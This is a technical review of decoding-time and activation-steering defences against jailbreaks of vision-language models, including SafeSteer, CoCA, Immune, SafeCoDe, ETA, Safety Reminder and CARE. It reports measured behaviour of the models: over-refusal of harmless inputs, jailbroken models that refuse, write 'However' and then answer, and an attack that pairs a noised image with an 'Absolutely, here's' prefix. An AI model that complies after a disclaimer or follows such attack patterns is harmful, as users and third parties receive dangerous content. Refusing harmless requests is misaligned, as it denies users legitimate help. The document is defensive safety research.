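For the image-conditioning shift, **d̂** points from text to image, so subtracting it moves the state towards text. This is essentially the corrected SafeSteer rule with a different contrast.

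In the main test, at layer 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model refused 15.9% of 63 attack prompts. Removing the image-conditioning shift raised this to 61.9%, while the random vector left it unchanged. Across the grid, removing the shift worked better than the random vector by a statistically significant margin in 13 of the 15 pairs, or 11 after correcting for 15 comparisons. It also worked better in later layers, with gains of 54 to 79 percentage points, compared with 6 to 29 in early layers.

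These results are good evidence that the direction matters, but the size of the effect is much less certain. A second run on the same model and layer, which mixed the prompts used to build the vector with the held-out ones, gave 34.9% instead of 61.9%. Including the calibration prompts should normally help, so the drop is puzzling. A third run, with 40 prompts, gave 32.5% at the standard strength. The paper describes a plateau there, but refusals kept rising, to 57.5% at 1.5 times that strength and 72.5% at double. The measured gain also depends on the scoring method. Averaged over all 15 pairs, it was 41 points with phrase matching but only 8 with a language-model judge.

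The next table shows the percentage of attack prompts each model refused in the run comparing all five candidates, at the latest layer tested. The instruction column gives results for a plain and an emphatic instruction.

| Model | No defence | Image-conditioning shift | Refusal direction | Attack-specific shift | Instruction | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 18.5 | 52.3 | 33.8 | 70.8 | 16.9 / 27.7 | 15.4 |
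| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 21.5 | 36.9 | 47.7 | 76.9 | 15.4 / 30.8 | 24.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 32.3 | 64.6 | 44.6 | 50.8 | 70.8 / 66.2 | 27.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 20.8 | 43.8 | 52.1 | 89.6 | 33.3 / 47.9 | 22.9 |
| Pixtral-12B | 21.3 | 74.5 | 68.1 | 53.2 | 17.0 / 76.6 | 23.4 |

No candidate is best on every model family. The attack-specific shift did best on LLaVA and Qwen2-VL at these layers, but it lowered refusals from 26.2% to 16.9% at Pixtral's earliest layer. On Qwen2.5-VL, the instruction did best at all three layers. This weakens the case for methods that need access to hidden states, since anyone can add a sentence to a prompt.

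The instruction probably didn't work by making Qwen2.5-VL ignore images. On multiple-choice questions about images, the model scored 73.5% both with and without the instruction, compared with 26.5% when it was given no image. It may have interpreted the instruction as a warning that something was wrong with the image.

Yin and colleagues also ranked the candidates on refusals and accuracy together. A candidate led for a model-layer pair if no other candidate beat it on both measures. The emphatic instruction led in nine pairs, the image-conditioning shift and the attack-specific shift in seven each, and the refusal direction and the random vector in two each. Both of the random vector's leads were on Pixtral and came from accuracy gains small enough to be noise, so these counts are a weak basis for choosing a defence.

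The accuracy figures may contain an error. The image-conditioning shift and the refusal direction have identical accuracies in all 15 pairs on a Chinese-culture test and all 15 on an English one, even though their cosine similarity is at most 0.65 and they produce quite different refusal rates. The accuracy runs may have used the same vector for both. If they did, and that vector wasn't the image-conditioning shift, the data can't support the paper's finding that the shift is the only candidate to preserve accuracy in every family. The tests also contain no harmless questions on alarming subjects, where false refusals are most likely.

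The audit does establish well that the presence of an image has a consistent effect. In every pair, every prompt shifted at least partly along the average direction, and the average shifts for harmless and attack images had a cosine similarity of at least 0.75. At layer 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, attack images moved the state farther in much the same direction than harmless images did. The text-based refusal direction overlapped with the image shift in all 15 pairs, but only partly, with an average cosine of 0.35.

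Both of SafeSteer's prompt sets include an image, so subtracting one set's mean from the other's cancels most of the shift caused by the presence of an image. The audit's success with that shift is therefore not evidence for SafeSteer's vector.

### Reusing a vector on another model

A vector built from one set of prompts can work on another set for the same model. Liu, Shang and colleagues built a CMRM vector from VLSafe and applied it to a different set of jailbreak prompts, where it reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate of unsafe answers from 21.52% to 6.06%.

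A vector can be moved from one model to another only if their hidden states have the same number of dimensions. In the audit, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Pixtral-12B were the only such pair, with 5,120 dimensions each. Their image-conditioning shifts had a cosine similarity of 0.04 or less, so they were almost unrelated.

At layer 20, Pixtral refused 15% of 20 attack prompts without a defence, 75% with its own vector and 10% with LLaVA's. LLaVA refused 40% without a defence, 45% with its own vector and 40% with Pixtral's. The LLaVA results are weak evidence about whether vectors transfer between models, because even its own vector barely raised refusals.

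The failure is unsurprising because training gives no particular meaning to the 300th number in a hidden state, so two models can represent the same concept along completely different directions. Twenty prompts and one pair of models are a small sample, but the default assumption should be that each model needs its own vector. To calibrate the vector, Yin and colleagues needed only 50 to 97 prompts with harmless images per model and layer, and a few minutes on one graphics processor.

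### Layers that separate harm but don't control refusals

Zeng and colleagues chose SafeSteer's final layer because harmful and harmless inputs were easiest to tell apart there. Karamat, Hassan and Chamon (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Safety Geometry in Vision-Language Models*, show why that may be a poor way to choose a layer for steering. They steered the image encoder of Qwen3-VL-4B, not its language model, so their layer numbers don't carry over to SafeSteer.

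At each layer they computed **ê**, the unit vector from the mean state for safe inputs to the mean for unsafe ones. They then amplified or reduced the part of each visual token's state that lies along it:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha(\mathbf{h}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{e}})\,\hat{\mathbf{e}}$$

At layer 20 of the encoder, safe and unsafe pictures separated clearly along **ê**. But when the method steered layers 18 to 20, the model refused between 80% and 84% of unsafe inputs at every strength, compared with 84% without steering. Steering layers 7 to 10 had a much larger effect. The table gives the results for those layers when the method steered all visual tokens. The harmless inputs were deliberately difficult.

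| Strength α | Unsafe inputs refused | Harmless inputs refused |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 96% | 88% |
| −2 | 82% | 30% |
| 0 (no steering) | 84% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 24% |
| 1 | 94% | 60% |
| 2 | 70% | 44% |
| 4 | 6% | 8% |

A strength of 1 raises refusals of unsafe inputs from 84% to 94%, but it also nearly doubles refusals of harmless inputs, from 32% to 60%, which a test on unsafe inputs alone would miss. The gap between the two rates shrinks from 52 points to 34, so the model has become more cautious but worse at telling unsafe inputs from harmless ones.

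The effect also reverses as the strength increases. A strength of 4 almost eliminated refusals, while −4 made the model refuse nearly everything. Large changes of either sign may damage the visual information, and the study did not test random vectors of the same length to rule this out. Steering only the summary token and the first ten patch tokens had almost no effect at any strength.

Scaling the hidden states without choosing a direction produced similar trade-offs. Multiplying the states in encoder layers 18 to 22 by 1.15 raised refusals of unsafe inputs from 72% to 96%, but it also raised refusals of difficult harmless inputs from 26% to 91%. On ordinary captioned photographs, false refusals rose only from zero to 8%, and accuracy on a text-only knowledge test didn't change. A builder who tested the defence only on everyday pictures and general knowledge would therefore miss most of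 the increase in false refusals.

A fairer way to choose SafeSteer's layer would be to steer several layers in turn, once with the alignment vector and once with a random vector of the same length. The best layer is the one where the alignment vector increases refusals of harmful pictures without increasing refusals of harmless pictures that look alarming. A probe's accuracy can narrow the list of layers to try, but it can't replace this test.

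## Reweighting the next-token probabilities

A defence can also change the logits directly, without altering the hidden states that the model computes them from. The builder then doesn't have to choose a layer or vector, but still needs a signal that separates refusals from harmful openings. Whatever the signal, raising a refusal token's logit by *a* relative to a compliant token's multiplies the odds of the refusal token over the compliant one by *e*ᵃ. An increase of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7, and an increase of 3 by about 20.

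SafeDecoding, the text-only predecessor of these designs, uses a second model trained to be safer. According to the survey *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024), the method combines this expert model's next-token probabilities with the original model's over the first few tokens. If the original gave a refusal token 5% and the expert gave it 95%, an equal blend would give it 50%. The expert has to be trained and kept in memory, which later designs try to avoid.

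### CoCA: amplifying a safety sentence

CoCA gets two sets of logits from one model by giving it two prompts. Gao and colleagues had already found that a safety sentence in the instructions makes LLaVA refuse more often. CoCA measures how much the sentence changes each logit and then exaggerates the change:

$$P = \operatorname{softmax}\big(\mathbf{z}_S + \alpha(\mathbf{z}_S - \mathbf{z}_0)\big)$$

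Here **z**_S contains the logits when the prompt includes the safety sentence, **z**₀ contains the logits when it doesn't, and α is the strength, which Gao and colleagues set to 4. Both prompts contain the same picture, question and partial answer. The next table shows an invented example with two possible tokens.

| | Refusal logit | Compliance logit | Chance of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the sentence | 0.5 | 3.5 | 5% |
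| With the sentence | 1.5 | 3.0 | 18% |
| Change due to the sentence | +1.0 | −0.5 | |
| CoCA at strength 4 | 5.5 | 1.0 | 99% |

The formula starts from logits that already include the sentence's effect, so a strength of 4 multiplies that effect by five. The sentence alone moves the gap by 1.5 in favour of refusal, and CoCA moves it by 7.5.

CoCA's appeal is that the two sets of logits should be nearly equal for a harmless request, leaving little to amplify. But the formula amplifies every effect of the sentence, including accidental ones. In terms of probabilities, a token's weight at strength 4 is

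$$\frac{p_S^5}{p_0^4}$$

Suppose a sensible token has a probability of 90% under both prompts, and the sentence raises an irrelevant token from 0.01% to 0.1%. Their weights are 0.9 and 10, so the irrelevant token becomes about eleven times as likely as the sensible one. Applying the formula only to a small candidate set would prevent this.

### What CoCA did for LLaVA in 2024

Gao and colleagues tested CoCA mainly on LLaVA-1.5-7B, which refused far fewer harmful requests than current models do. Across six scenarios of MM-SafetyBench, the average share of harmful answers to images of rendered words fell from 57.2% to 43.3% with the safety sentence and to 25.5% with CoCA. For generated pictures, the shares were 25.6%, 22.3% and 18.6%. When an image combined both, 47.7% of answers were still harmful with CoCA, down from 62.5%.

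This pattern fits the formula, since the sentence alone does little against generated pictures and multiplying a small effect by five gives a modest improvement. On FigStep's typeset requests, CoCA reduced harmful answers from 76.0% to 42.7%.

CoCA helped the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA proportionally more than the smaller model. On illegal-activity requests with rendered words, harmful answers fell from 36.1% to 4.1% for the larger model and from 52.5% to 17.5% for the smaller one. Gao and colleagues suggest that a larger model understands the sentence better, which makes the difference between the two sets of logits more informative.

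The main tests also gave CoCA an advantage that a general assistant wouldn't have. Gao and colleagues tailored the safety sentence to each scenario, so in the malware tests it mentioned malware. They also compared four wordings of the sentence on rendered-word images. Each pair of figures in the table gives the percentage of harmful answers, first with the sentence alone and then with CoCA.

| Safety sentence | Illegal activity | Hate speech | Malware |
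|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5 | 36.1 | 68.2 |
| General rule against harmful content | 42.2 / 28.8 | 23.3 / 14.1 | 52.2 / 45.5 |
| General rule plus the tested category | 36.0 / 17.5 | 27.6 / 17.7 | 45.5 / 27.3 |
| Tested category only | 36.0 / 18.5 | 18.4 / 12.2 | 50.0 / 20.4 |
| Tested category with a long list of examples | 41.2 / 54.6 | 22.0 / 38.7 | 45.5 / 59.1 |

The general rule is the most realistic choice for an assistant that must handle any subject. It worked about as well as the tailored rules on hate speech but much worse on malware.

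The long sentence forbade illegal activities and listed examples, including drug trafficking, money laundering and hacking. As an ordinary instruction, it reduced harmful answers in all three scenarios. Amplifying it cancelled that improvement, and the results for illegal activity and hate speech were slightly worse than with no defence.

Gao and colleagues think that a complicated sentence produces a difference in logits that confuses the model. Amplification may also worsen the sentence's failures on individual requests. Suppose a model would refuse a request 60% of the time, and the long sentence lowers the logit gap between refusing and complying by 0.5, perhaps because naming crimes makes words about them more likely. The refusal rate falls to 48% with the sentence alone, but to 11% with CoCA. A sentence that helps on average can therefore become harmful once amplified, so builders should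 test the exact wording at the amplification strength they plan to use.

CoCA had little effect on most measures of ordinary ability. The MM-Vet score rose from 31.6 to 32.8, and accuracy on two sets of visual questions fell by 0.6 and 0.2 points. On MME, a broad multiple-choice test, the perception score rose from 1371.2 to 1385.5, but the cognition score fell from 355.7 to 319.3. That drop of about 10% is hard to reconcile with the claim that CoCA preserves the model's abilities. None of these tests measures how often the model refuses harmless questions that sound alarming, which is the most likely problem with giving a safety sentence five times its normal effect. Later retests by other groups were also less favourable to CoCA.

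### Immune: adding a reward for safety

CoCA depends on how well the protected model responds to an instruction. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Immune*, use a separate reward model, which scores how safe a possible continuation would be. At each step, Immune looks for the probabilities π that maximise

$$\sum_v \pi_v R_v - \beta\sum_v \pi_v\log\frac{\pi_v}{p_v}$$

where *p*ᵥ is the original probability of token *v* and *R*ᵥ is its safety reward. The first term favours safe tokens. The second penalises departures from the original model, and β sets the size of the penalty. The solution is

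$$\pi_v \propto p_v\,e^{R_v/\beta}$$

which amounts to adding *R*ᵥ/β to the token's log-probability. This has the same form as the rule that keeps the model's probabilities when resampling by probe score, with a trained reward model in place of the probe.

In the earlier example, the model refuses 5% of the time without a safety sentence. If the reward is 2 for the refusal token and −1 for the compliant one, the chance of refusal rises to about 50% when β is 1 and about 95% when β is 0.5.

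Reweighting depends on the reward model's ability to judge an answer from its first few tokens. An answer that begins with "To" could become bomb-making instructions or a warning about explosives, so the reward for "To" should reflect the answers likely to follow. If the danger is in the image, the reward model must also recognise it there.

### What the guarantee assumes

In the 2024 abstract on their project page, Ghosal and colleagues claimed "provable guarantees against jailbreaks". In the 2025 conference proceedings abstract, they claimed only "insights on why it improves safety", which fits the mathematics better.

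The proof compares two average safety rewards. One belongs to an ideally safe model that receives ordinary prompts, and the other to the defended model when it receives an attacker's prompts. The difference is at most

$$R_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{\bar R - R_{\min}}{2\tau}} + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{*}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

*R*_max and *R*_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards, and *R̄* is the average reward for ordinary prompts. A smaller τ means the attacker departs further from ordinary prompts to get unsafe answers. The last term measures how far the original model, π_ref, is from the ideally safe one, π*.

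The bound depends on three main assumptions: the reward has an upper limit, the attacker's prompts follow a particular distribution around ordinary ones, and the decoding method solves its optimisation problem exactly. A real attacker's prompts may not follow that distribution, and a system that scores just a few candidates at each step can only approximate the exact solution.

Even if the assumptions hold, the bound can be very loose. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and ordinary prompts have an average reward of 0.9. The difference can't exceed 1, but the first term of the bound alone is 0.67 when τ is 1. When τ is 0.1, that term is 2.1, so the bound excludes no possible difference.

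The proof's discussion treats the second term as very small, on the grounds that most current models have already had safety training. But if the original model were already close to ideally safe under attack, there would be little need for Immune. The bound also applies to the reward model's scores, not to harm itself, so an attack that fools the reward model can succeed without violating the bound. The experiments used fixed sets of attacks, none of which adapted to the defence.

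### Immune's results

Ghosal and colleagues report that Immune reduced the success rate of text-based jailbreaks on LLaVA-1.6 by 57.82% compared with no defence and 16.78% compared with the best competing defence. These appear to be percentage points, as the percent sign is used that way elsewhere in the paper. Across several models, the average attack success rate fell from 52.56% to 11.51%, while the MM-Vet score fell only from 34.07 to 33.75. Immune worked best with ten candidates per step.

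Comparing Immune with safety training helps separate the effect of its reward from the effect of acting during decoding. On a set of image-and-text jailbreaks, attacks on the undefended Qwen-VL succeeded 22.99% of the time. Training the model on a dataset of preference ratings reduced this to 18.07%, and Immune reduced it to 8.58%. But when Immune used a reward derived from the same preference-trained model, the rate was 15.32%. Most of Immune's advantage over training in this test therefore came from using a better safety reward, and about three points came from acting during decoding.

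These results are for older models. The retest in SafeRI showed that adding the same kind of reward to a newer, safer model can make its refusals less reliable.

### Requests whose danger is only in the picture

The question "How do I run faster?" is harmless in a park but dangerous on a narrow path beside a cliff. A safety sentence about illegal activities doesn't help with the cliff, because nothing illegal is happening. The model has to notice the cliff and connect it with running.

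MSSBench tests this with 1,820 pairs of a harmless request and a picture, half of them safe and half dangerous. In the chat cases, a person asks for advice, such as how to swing a baseball bat at full force while standing in an office. In the embodied cases, the model plans actions for a household assistant, such as microwaving the object in its hand when that object is a credit card. A model that answers every request scores 50%.

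Liu and colleagues, whose five-step adjustment of refusal tokens came up earlier, developed SafeCoDe for such requests. They first tested models with the real pictures and with blank ones. Qwen2.5-VL-7B responded correctly to 7.33% of the dangerous chat cases either way. With the real pictures, it also refused 5.83% of the safe cases, so it was barely more likely to refuse a dangerous case than a safe one.

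The equal scores suggest that the model relied mostly on the text, but they don't prove that it ignored the pictures. It may have refused different requests in the two conditions, and a rate so near zero can't fall much further. Pictures did affect refusals on MOSSBench, a set of 300 harmless requests with pictures that can cause false refusals. Blank images raised LLaVA-1.6-7B's refusal rate there from 7.33% to 11.67%.

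### How SafeCoDe works

SafeCoDe makes a second copy of the picture and adds random noise to every pixel. The noise obscures the objects but leaves some of the colours and rough textures. The method then subtracts part of the noised picture's logits from the real picture's:

$$\mathbf{z}_{\text{cd}} = \mathbf{z}(\text{real}) - 0.3\,\mathbf{z}(\text{noised})$$

This favours tokens that are more likely with the real picture than with a noised copy. For a picture of someone mixing dangerous chemicals, the model gave "sorry" a probability of 22% at the third token with the real picture and 11% with the noised one. For a picture of a properly stored pill bottle, the figures were 5% and 14%, so the contrast made a refusal less likely.

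SafeCoDe gets its safety judgement from other models, not from the contrast. A stronger model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, captions the picture. A judge, also GPT-4o, then receives the picture, the caption and the request, and returns one word, "safe" or "unsafe". For the first five tokens, SafeCoDe adds 1 to the logit of every refusal token if the verdict is "unsafe" and subtracts 1 if it's "safe".

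Suppose the model is given the picture of the cliff and assigns refusal a logit of 1.0 and compliance a logit of 3.0, so the chance of refusal is 12%. With the noised picture, the logits are 0 and 3.0. Contrasting the two sets gives logits of 1.0 and 2.1, which raises the chance of refusal to 25%. An "unsafe" verdict then raises it to 48%, while a "safe" verdict lowers it to 11%.

When the picture doesn't matter and both versions give the same logits, the subtraction still multiplies them all by 0.7, which is equivalent to raising the temperature from 1 to about 1.4. A correct token with a 97% probability against a single rival would fall to 92%. Greedy search would still choose it, but random sampling would make more mistakes. CoCA's version of the contrast avoids this because it leaves the logits unchanged when both inputs produce the same ones.

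### Results on dangerous and harmless pictures

The table shows the percentage of dangerous MSSBench cases that each model handled correctly and the percentage of harmless MOSSBench requests it refused. Each pair gives the result without and then with SafeCoDe.

| Model | Dangerous chat, correct | Dangerous embodied, correct | Harmless, refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 2.50 / 30.10 | 1.05 / 72.22 | 7.33 / 6.00 |
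| Idefics-9B | 5.50 / 31.61 | 2.91 / 60.00 | 18.33 / 8.67 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7.33 / 13.57 | 14.51 / 47.78 | 5.02 / 3.67 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 12.77 / 36.96 | 11.11 / 35.56 | 23.67 / 6.33 |

SafeCoDe improved both kinds of result on all four models, which is unusual for a safety defence. Even with SafeCoDe, the models mishandled most of the dangerous chat cases, and Qwen2.5-VL mishandled more than 86% of them. Idefics also became overcautious on MSSBench's safe chat cases, where its accuracy fell from 97.00% to 86.45%.

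Liu and colleagues count refusals by matching stock phrases, so a refusal given for the wrong reason can still count. In one case, Qwen2.5-VL declined to put an object in the microwave because it couldn't see a microwave, without mentioning any danger. But a blind review by two people supports the overall result. They judged 200 of Qwen3-VL-32B's responses under each method, half to dangerous requests and half to harmless ones. The share with the right safety decision rose from 57.5% without a defence to 74.0% with SafeCoDe, and the share that invented visual evidence fell from 18.5% to 8.0%.

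The contributions of the contrast and the verdict vary by model. On Qwen3-VL-32B, the contrast alone handled 37.29% of dangerous chat cases correctly, slightly more than the full method. It handled only 12.22% of embodied cases correctly, so nearly all the improvement there required the verdict. On LLaVA, the verdict alone did slightly better in chat (32.44%) than the full method, but adding the contrast helped on embodied cases and reduced false refusals. Another table in the paper lists identical results for the contrast alone and the full method on Qwen3-VL-32B, which looks like a copying error.

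SafeCoDe also works with two pictures at once by adding noise to both. On the hard part of a benchmark where the danger can depend on the combination of pictures, it reduced Qwen3-VL-32B's rate of harmful answers from 87.9% to 59.2%.

### How much of the work does the judge do?

Because SafeCoDe relies on GPT-4o, it may mainly pass on a stronger model's judgments. Liu and colleagues point out that GPT-4o scored only 53.27% on MSSBench when it answered the requests itself, compared with 64.96% for Qwen3-VL-32B with SafeCoDe. But GPT-4o did much better when its only task was to decide whether a request was safe. The table shows how several judges performed alone and when they supplied the verdict for Qwen3-VL-32B.

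| Judge | Judge's accuracy on MSSBench | SafeCoDe's accuracy on MSSBench | Harmless MOSSBench requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 58.20 | 55.85 | 14.83 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, trained on safety data | 64.40 | 60.80 | 9.95 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 68.17 | 62.99 | 7.67 |
| GPT-4o | 73.23 | 64.96 | 6.33 |

Every judge was more accurate than the system it guided. On MSSBench, refusing whenever GPT-4o returned "unsafe" would probably have worked better than SafeCoDe. This is partly because the adjustment is small. Adding 1 to the logit of a refusal token with a 2% probability raises that probability only to about 5%, so a correct verdict often fails to change the answer. With a larger adjustment, the answer would match the judge's verdict more often, including when the verdict is wrong. The results don't show how many harmless MOSSBench requests each judge would have blocked alone.

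The judge's instructions may also help it. One of their worked examples, the question about running faster beside a cliff, is the same kind of case that MSSBench tests.

Qwen3-VL-32B scored 53.39% without a defence and 62.99% when it served as its own judge and assessed the requests separately, so it could detect many dangers that it missed while answering. This is encouraging for a builder who doesn't want to send users' pictures to another company, but running the whole system independently would mean replacing the captioner as well as the judge.

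A more accurate judge would not fix all of SafeCoDe's failures. In a sample of 200 dangerous cases that SafeCoDe missed on Qwen3-VL-32B, Liu and colleagues attributed only 15.5% to a wrong "safe" verdict, compared with 36% to overlooking something in the picture and 27% to failing to connect the scene with the request.

### Extra passes and extra models

| Method | Source of the safety signal | Extra work for each answer | Extra models |
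|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDecoding | A safer expert model | A pass through the expert for each of the first few tokens | The expert, which needs training |
| CoCA | The effect of a safety sentence | A second prefill and a second pass for every token | None |
| Immune | A safety reward | Reward scores for the candidates at every token | A reward model |
| SafeCoDe | A noised picture and a verdict | A second prefill, extra passes, a caption and a verdict | A captioner and a judge, although one model can do both jobs |

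CoCA is the simplest method to install, but it roughly doubles the computation. The safety sentence changes the hidden states, so the system must keep a separate key-value cache for each prompt and process the image twice.

Immune needs more scores, 1,000 for a 100-token answer with ten candidates per step, but took less time. Its average response time on LLaVA-1.5 was 4.98 seconds, compared with 3.52 seconds for ordinary decoding and 7.02 seconds for CoCA on the same hardware. Immune took 14% longer than ordinary decoding on MiniGPT-4-13B and more than twice as long on Qwen-VL.

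Liu and colleagues report an overhead of 15% to 24% for SafeCoDe on Qwen3-VL-32B, but their baseline already includes the passes on the noised picture. On MOSSBench, generation with the contrast took 13.82 seconds per request, and the judge added 3.33 seconds. If the contrast doubled the generation time, as a second pass roughly does for CoCA, the total time would be about 2.5 times that of the undefended model. If the system processes the noised picture only for the first five tokens, the overhead would be much smaller. The judge's delay matters most in live chat, because the system can't choose the first word until the judge finishes.

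## Going back to rewrite a block or a sentence

Changing the next token works best before an answer has gone wrong. Later, the harm may be apparent only from a whole phrase. "Mix the two powders" could come from a cake recipe or from bomb-making instructions, and no single word in it is dangerous. Ma and colleagues' SafeRI starts its corrections at a particular token, but they concede that unsafe content doesn't always begin at one identifiable token.

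A defence that replaces only the next token also has to counteract any harmful text already in the context. A defence can instead delete that text by returning to an earlier point in the key-value cache, then generate a replacement, usually after changing something so that the second attempt differs.

### ETA: picking the best of several sentences

ETA (Evaluating Then Aligning), the defence that Ding and colleagues built, rewrites an answer one sentence at a time:

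1. Use CLIP to compare the picture with a sentence listing kinds of unsafe content. A similarity of 0.16 or more raises an image alarm.
2. Let the model answer, then score the whole answer with a reward model. A score of 0.06 or less raises an answer alarm.
3. Return the answer unless both alarms have gone off.
4. Otherwise, discard it and start a new one with "As an AI assistant,".
5. Sample five candidates for the next sentence, keep the one with the highest score, and repeat until the answer is complete.

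The reward model can't process pictures. Without the picture, a question such as "how to make this item?" looks harmless, so a refusal could score worse than instructions. ETA therefore gives the reward model a general request for a safe response instead of the user's question.

Candidate sentence *o*ᵢ gets the score

$$S_i = \alpha_i\,\max\big(\cos(\mathbf{c}_{\text{image}},\mathbf{c}_{o_i}),\,0\big) + R(o_1,\dots,o_i)$$

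where the **c** vectors come from CLIP and *R* is the reward for the answer so far, including the candidate. The first term favours sentences that relate to the picture. Its weight α is 0 for the first sentence and 1/*i* after that, so it matters less as the answer goes on. Suppose one candidate has a similarity of 0.25 and a reward of 0.10, and a safer one has 0.15 and 0.14. As second sentences they score 0.225 and 0.215, so ETA keeps the first. As fifth sentences they score 0.15 and 0.17, and ETA keeps the safer one.

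Ding and colleagues compared several gates on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers to harmful requests, the accuracy on TextVQA (questions about text in photographs), and the percentage of inputs each gate misjudged.

| When ETA rewrites | Unsafe answers | TextVQA accuracy | Misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 46.04 | 58.20 | – |
| Image alarm | 12.45 | 55.52 | 4.44 |
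| Answer alarm | 13.21 | 57.57 | 1.76 |
| Either alarm | 11.70 | 55.11 | 5.98 |
| Both alarms | 16.98 | 58.15 | 0.34 |

Requiring both alarms to go off almost eliminates the drop in performance on ordinary questions, but lowers the safety score by about four points compared with using the answer alarm alone. Harmful questions paired with harmless pictures are likely to get through, because they should rarely set off the image alarm. Ding and colleagues used only the answer alarm for requests without a picture.

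On FigStep's typeset requests, ETA reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe answers from 58.6% to 7.8%, while ECSO, which answers again from a caption, reduced them to 37.4%. ECSO did better on the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, with 15.0% against ETA's 22.6%. The two methods differed most on an attack that combines an image containing optimised noise with an instruction to begin "Absolutely, here's". Under this attack, the smaller LLaVA gave unsafe answers 97.5% of the time without a defence, 95.0% with ECSO and 22.5% with ETA. ETA also reduced unsafe answers on FigStep from 41.6% to 8.2% for Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, a newer model.

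Ding and colleagues report that ETA adds only 0.1 seconds per response, but they measured this on multiple-choice tests, where answers are short and rarely trigger a correction. In a chat, the user would see nothing until the model had finished the whole answer and the reward model had scored it.

### When a refusal continues with "However"

The safe opening alone reduced LLaVA's rate of unsafe answers only from 46.04% to 30.94%. In many of the failures, the model refused, then wrote "However" and answered anyway. A refusal doesn't remove the request from the context, so the model can still go on to answer it after a polite disclaimer. The sentence search alone did about as well as the safe opening, at 32.08%, and using both lowered the rate to 16.98%.

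Even with the search, the model can still return to harmful content after refusing. In one of Ding and colleagues' examples, a user asks how a notorious thief would get past car alarms. With the search on and "I cannot" as the opening, the model declined to give specific methods, then offered to discuss general tactics, including equipment for bypassing the alarm. With "As an AI assistant" as the opening, it refused and gave advice on protecting a car. ETA always keeps the best of its five candidates, even if all five are bad. With a minimum score, the system could end the answer after the refusal if no candidate were good enough.

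### Safety Reminder: interrupting the middle of an answer

*SafetyReminder* (Tang, Xin and colleagues, AAAI 2026) described a related pattern called delayed safety awareness. For example, a jailbroken model gives the steps for hacking a computer, then closes with a note that hacking is illegal. In answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, words of caution clustered at the beginning and end and were rare in between. The hidden states for harmful and harmless requests were likewise easy to tell apart at the first token but overlapped midway through the answer.

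Their defence uses a soft prompt made of four learned vectors that take the place of word embeddings and don't correspond to actual words. After every 16 tokens of the answer, the system temporarily appends the soft prompt, and a probe much like SafeSteer's scores the resulting hidden state. If the score exceeds 0.8, the soft prompt stays and the model continues from there, ideally with a refusal. Otherwise, the system removes it and the model continues the answer as before.

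Tang and colleagues trained the soft prompt on 512 examples, half of them harmful. They cut each answer off at a random point and added the soft prompt. The target was a refusal if the beginning was harmful and the rest of the original answer otherwise. A second loss rewarded hidden states that the probe classified correctly.

Training the soft prompt only on the second loss, which makes the harm readable to the probe, barely helped. Averaged over four tests on LLaVA, it lowered the attack success rate from 78.4% with no defence to 74.7%. So a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. Training only on the target answers lowered the rate to 19.7%, and using both losses lowered it to 6.2%.

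Across six tests, the full method reduced the average attack success rate from 76.1% to 5.0% on LLaVA and from 50.0% to 4.7% on Qwen2-VL. MM-Vet scores hardly changed, and refusals on that test rose from 2.3% to 3.7% on LLaVA. Neither result shows how the soft prompt affects harmless questions on alarming subjects.

Safety Reminder redirects a harmful answer without deleting the text already generated. In the paper's example, the answer introduces a phishing attack on a large company and then switches to an apology. Unless the system holds text back, the user receives at least the first 16 tokens of a harmful answer.

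SafeRI keeps the earlier text too. Ma and colleagues trained its extra weights on answers cut just before the first clearly risky token, each followed by a transition such as "I should stop here" and a safe continuation. Its alarm takes effect one token late, because the pass that produces the alarm has already produced the logits for the next token. The position of the cut is a compromise, because an early cut causes unnecessary corrections and a late one lets some harmful text through.

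### CARE: holding back the last 40 tokens

CARE (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) delays its output so that it can remove flagged text before the user sees it. (Other methods use the same name.) The system keeps the newest 40 tokens in a buffer and releases older ones as new ones arrive. Every 20 tokens, a guard model checks the question and the whole answer so far, including the buffer. If the guard model raises an alarm, the system deletes the buffer, moves the key-value cache back 40 tokens and has the model fill the buffer again, up to five times. Hu, Huang and colleagues tested CARE only on text, with Qwen2.5-7B and questions from the BeaverTails safety dataset.

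With this schedule, the guard checks each token together with at least 20 later ones before the user sees it, which helps when harm becomes clear only over a phrase. A longer buffer would give the guard more context but make the user wait longer.

If the model writes 50 tokens a second, a 40-token buffer delays the first visible text by 40/50 = 0.8 seconds. Each retry adds another 0.8 seconds, so an answer that uses all five keeps the user waiting for 4.8 seconds in total. Hu and colleagues measure this delay in wait tokens,

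$$w = b(1+r)$$

where *b* is the buffer length and *r* is the number of retries. The measure leaves out the time the guard needs. In their experiments the guard had 13 billion parameters, more than the model it was guarding, and it had to be loaded onto the graphics processor for each check.

Intervening only after an alarm did much less damage to answer quality than intervening at every token. Hu and colleagues subtracted the logits of an uncensored copy of the model, which makes harmful tokens less likely. Doing this at every token cut the rate of harmful answers from 12.28% to 6.55%, but a model judge almost never preferred the answers to GPT-4o's. Doing it only after an alarm cut the rate to 4.57%, with a win rate of 49.63% against GPT-4o.

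### Why plain retries achieve so little

If each retry is independently safe with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* retries is safe is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.2, five retries would produce at least one safe answer 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% of the time. CARE's plain retries did much worse, lowering the share of harmful answers only from 12.28% to 10.06%, a reduction of about 18%. Under the formula with *n* = 5, that would mean each retry had only about a 4% chance of being safe.

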